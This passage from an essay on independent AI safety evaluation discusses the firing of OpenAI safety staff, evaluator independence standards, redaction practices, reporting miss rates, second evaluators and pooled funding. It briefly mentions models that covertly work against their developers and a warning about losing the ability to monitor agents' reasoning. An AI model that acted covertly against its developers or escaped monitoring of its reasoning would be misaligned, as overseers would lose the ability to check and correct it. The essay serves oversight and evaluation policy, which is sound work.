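Evaluators also depend on what employees are willing to tell them, so OpenAI's firing of Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang around the start of October 2026 became part of the argument. All three worked on safety. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

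Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. He wrote that the company told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "[T]alking to METR was my job," he added in a post reproduced by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed he was actually fired because he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any intellectual property. Wang warned that remaining staff would conclude that working closely with outsiders could get them fired.

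OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had all broken clear policies on sensitive information. Its research leaders wrote, in a statement carried by Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that the breach went beyond what the three had described in their public letter and that OpenAI has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They agreed with the letter about the value of outside assessors but declined to discuss individual cases further.

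Nobody outside the company can tell which account is right, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence and the three say they haven't seen it. The three may have broken a rule that OpenAI enforced in good faith, but the effect on evaluations could be similar either way. Employees who don't know what they may share will tell an evaluator less than the rules allow, and the evaluator may never learn what was missing. Published rules on what staff may share, agreed with the evaluator, would reduce that risk without anyone having to settle the dispute.

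### Standards for reports and for evaluators

Several groups have drafted standards so that each evaluator doesn't have to negotiate such terms from scratch. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for an evaluation to count as independent. The company under evaluation may not control the evaluator organisationally or financially, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest and complete a checklist. METR used AEF-1 for a risk report in May 2026. The Forum also lists Transluce and SecureBio as early adopters, and Transluce will document its OpenAI pilot under the standard.

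These adopters are evaluators applying a standard that evaluators wrote. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the Forum, also works for Transluce. In the most detailed criticism, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that someone with a serious conflict of interest could complete the checklist honestly and still appear independent. One question on the checklist is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the company or its direct competitors. Someone who left the company last month or is considering a job offer from it can answer no. By contrast, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months.

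Bak-Coleman found an example in METR's own disclosures for its Anthropic assessment. One evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, but the checklist answer about simultaneous employment was "No". AEF-1's general duty to disclose conflicts can cover such a case, and a conscientious evaluator will apply it. The checklist's gap matters more with a careless or dishonest evaluator, who could point to a completed checklist. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessors include a heading on cooling-off periods, which suggests that OpenAI saw the same problem.

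An evaluator can also have ties to a rival of the company it assesses. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, in 2025. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose any stake that Anthropic still holds, but the standard doesn't expressly stop a competitor from controlling an evaluator. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. He contrasts AEF-1 with the rules of two American heart associations, under which an expert with ties to a competing drug company may discuss a recommendation but not vote on it. Such limits don't rely on readers to correct for the conflict, which participants in the coin-jar experiment failed to do fully.

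AEF-1 mostly concerns the relationship between evaluator and company. STREAM, a reporting standard that researchers proposed in 2025, sets out what companies should report about tests of dangerous capabilities, starting with chemistry and biology, so that outsiders can judge how rigorous the tests were. An independent evaluator's report that left out its methods could meet AEF-1 but fail STREAM, while a company's full description of a weak test could do the reverse.

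AVERI has proposed a scale of assurance levels that rises from audits of limited length to continuous checking meant to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Readers could use an audit's level to judge how hard it would have been for a company to hide something, but not how often the auditor misses a danger that nobody is hiding.

### Withholding dangerous detail

Some information should stay out of public reports. If an evaluator finds a way to make a model help with a weapon, publishing the method would give it to the people the evaluation was meant to guard against. Financial Express makes this argument but insists that protecting technical details is different from protecting a company from embarrassment.

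Anthropic's redactions show how hard the distinction is to apply. The company told METR that it was removing information that could speed up other developers. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speedup would give rivals a roadmap and worsen the risks that worried METR. He also acknowledged that the information was commercially sensitive. Both reasons can be true, and a reader can't tell how much of the redacted material each would justify removing.

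An independent reviewer with security expertise could make that judgement, as Financial Express suggests. The public version would still include the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for each redaction and any material disagreement. A marker in the text would be far more useful than a black bar if it gave the type of evidence removed, who asked for the removal, the reason and the expiry date. It should also show whether the evidence made the evaluator more or less worried, unless that would reveal the secret. For example, a marker could read "benchmark scores for an unreleased model, removed at the company's request until June 2027 for commercial reasons, made us more concerned".

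### Rewriting a bare "passed"

In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) propose that an institution relying on an AI system's output should write a "validity case". It would state the exact claim, give the evidence for it and limit its use to what the evidence supports. The same discipline works for an evaluation. Using the figures of the opening example and some invented details, an evaluator could replace the word "passed" with this:

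> In November 2026 we tested version 3.2 of this system for ten working days, using the developer's public interface. We found none of the chemical and biological dangers we looked for. We did not test its hacking skills or how several copies behave together. In trials on systems whose flaws were known, our test missed 40 of every 100 dangerous systems and wrongly flagged 10 of every 100 safe ones. If 20 in every 100 systems like this are dangerous in the ways we test for, about 10 in every 100 that pass are dangerous. The developer did not pay us. It asked us to remove one technical detail, which did not affect our conclusion.

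The 40% miss rate is an estimate. If it came from a proficiency test in which the evaluator missed 20 of 50 flawed systems, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 54%. The chance that a passing system is dangerous would then be between 7% and 13%. Since most lay readers in the American and Norwegian trials misread a margin of error, that range may belong in a version for specialists.

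Readers may also disagree about how common dangerous systems are. An evaluator can help them by reporting how much a pass changes the odds that a system is safe. If a pass multiplies those odds by 2.25, someone who starts at a 5% chance of danger should move to about 2%, and someone who starts at 50% should move to about 31%.

No AI evaluator can yet report a miss rate measured by a proficiency test of any size. For now, an accurate disclosure would be "we do not know how often our test misses a dangerous system". That is uncomfortable to publish, but it is important for a regulator to know. If the test could catch anywhere from 10% to 95% of dangerous systems, a system that had a 20% chance of being dangerous before the test could have anywhere from a 1.4% to a 20% chance after passing.

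### A second evaluator

Better reports would still leave readers dependent on one evaluator's judgement. Mock jurors changed their minds most when a second expert testified, so adding a second evaluator is the safeguard with the strongest experimental evidence of influencing people. Nobody has tested it on readers of AI evaluations, and the mock trials didn't show whether a second opinion helps people tell good work from bad.

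OpenAI's four assessors each study a different question, so they don't supply second opinions in this sense. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo looks for models that covertly work against their developers, METR studies one large training run, Transluce reviews OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire analyses models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Their subjects overlap a little, but if one assessor makes a mistake, the others are unlikely to notice.

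Even two evaluators who test the same claim might share a blind spot. If each catches 60% of dangerous systems and their errors are independent, at least one of them catches 84%. But if 30% of dangerous systems can be identified only from records that the company shows to neither evaluator, the pair would catch only about 69%, even if their other errors were independent. Giving one evaluator wider access might find more dangers than adding a second under the same restrictions. Two evaluators who use the same AI model to do their reading could also share a blind spot.

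### Pooled funding

With pooled funding, someone other than the evaluated company would decide which evaluators get the money. CNBC reports that Anthropic supports the idea for the long term but for now is paying directly for evaluators from Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, because it considers the work urgent and no settled system exists.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) argues that many evaluators are small enough to become dependent on a single client. It cites the energy company Enron, whose auditor earned millions from it in consulting fees and ignored signs of fraud before the company collapsed. The paper's model is the German inspection system, which began after a brewery's steam boiler exploded in 1865 and more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect boilers.

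The best experimental evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had chosen and paid their own auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) randomly assigned some factories to a new system in which officials chose each auditor at random, paid a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other inspectors recheck some readings. Under this system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories cut their emissions.

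The experiment changed several things at once, so the pool alone may not explain the improvement. Rechecking was also easy, because a second inspector could measure the same chimney. AI evaluators have no equivalent check yet, and pooled funding for them is untested. Still, the result partly answers Scholl's objection to random assignment. Random assignment may remove the reason to invent better tests, but in Gujarat it coincided with far more honest use of existing ones.

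Paying evaluators from a pool would solve less for AI than it did for pollution because AI companies influence evaluators mainly through access, not money. METR already takes no fees from the companies it assesses, and it raised commitments of about $71 million from donors in six months of 2026, but it still needs a company's permission to see anything. Bak-Coleman lists future access among the pressures that AEF-1 can't address, and only a legal right of access would remove that pressure.

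Donations can create conflicts of interest too. In an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traces links between evaluators, charities and billionaires who have invested in AI companies. He asks whether readers would trust an oil-safety group with similar connections to BP and Shell. The links don't show that any donor changed a finding, and he says he is just as concerned about how the structure looks to the public. A pool funded by taxes or compulsory fees would be less open to this objection than one funded by donors.

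### Publishing disagreement

Publishing an evaluator's disagreements takes fewer resources than either of these safeguards. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is an example. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. A regulator who read only about the agreement would miss the more useful finding, which concerns how soon the company should start taking extra precautions.

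The experimental support for publishing disagreements is indirect. People in the coin-jar experiment discounted biased advice better when they could compare it with unbiased advice, and a published disagreement gives readers a similar comparison. Researchers haven't tested whether this helps officials judge AI evaluations. It could also mislead officials who hear only that the evaluator and the company disagree. METR and Anthropic, for example, disagreed about the threshold, not about whether the models were safe in July. A published dissent should therefore state what both sides accept, where they disagree, and what evidence would settle the disagreement.
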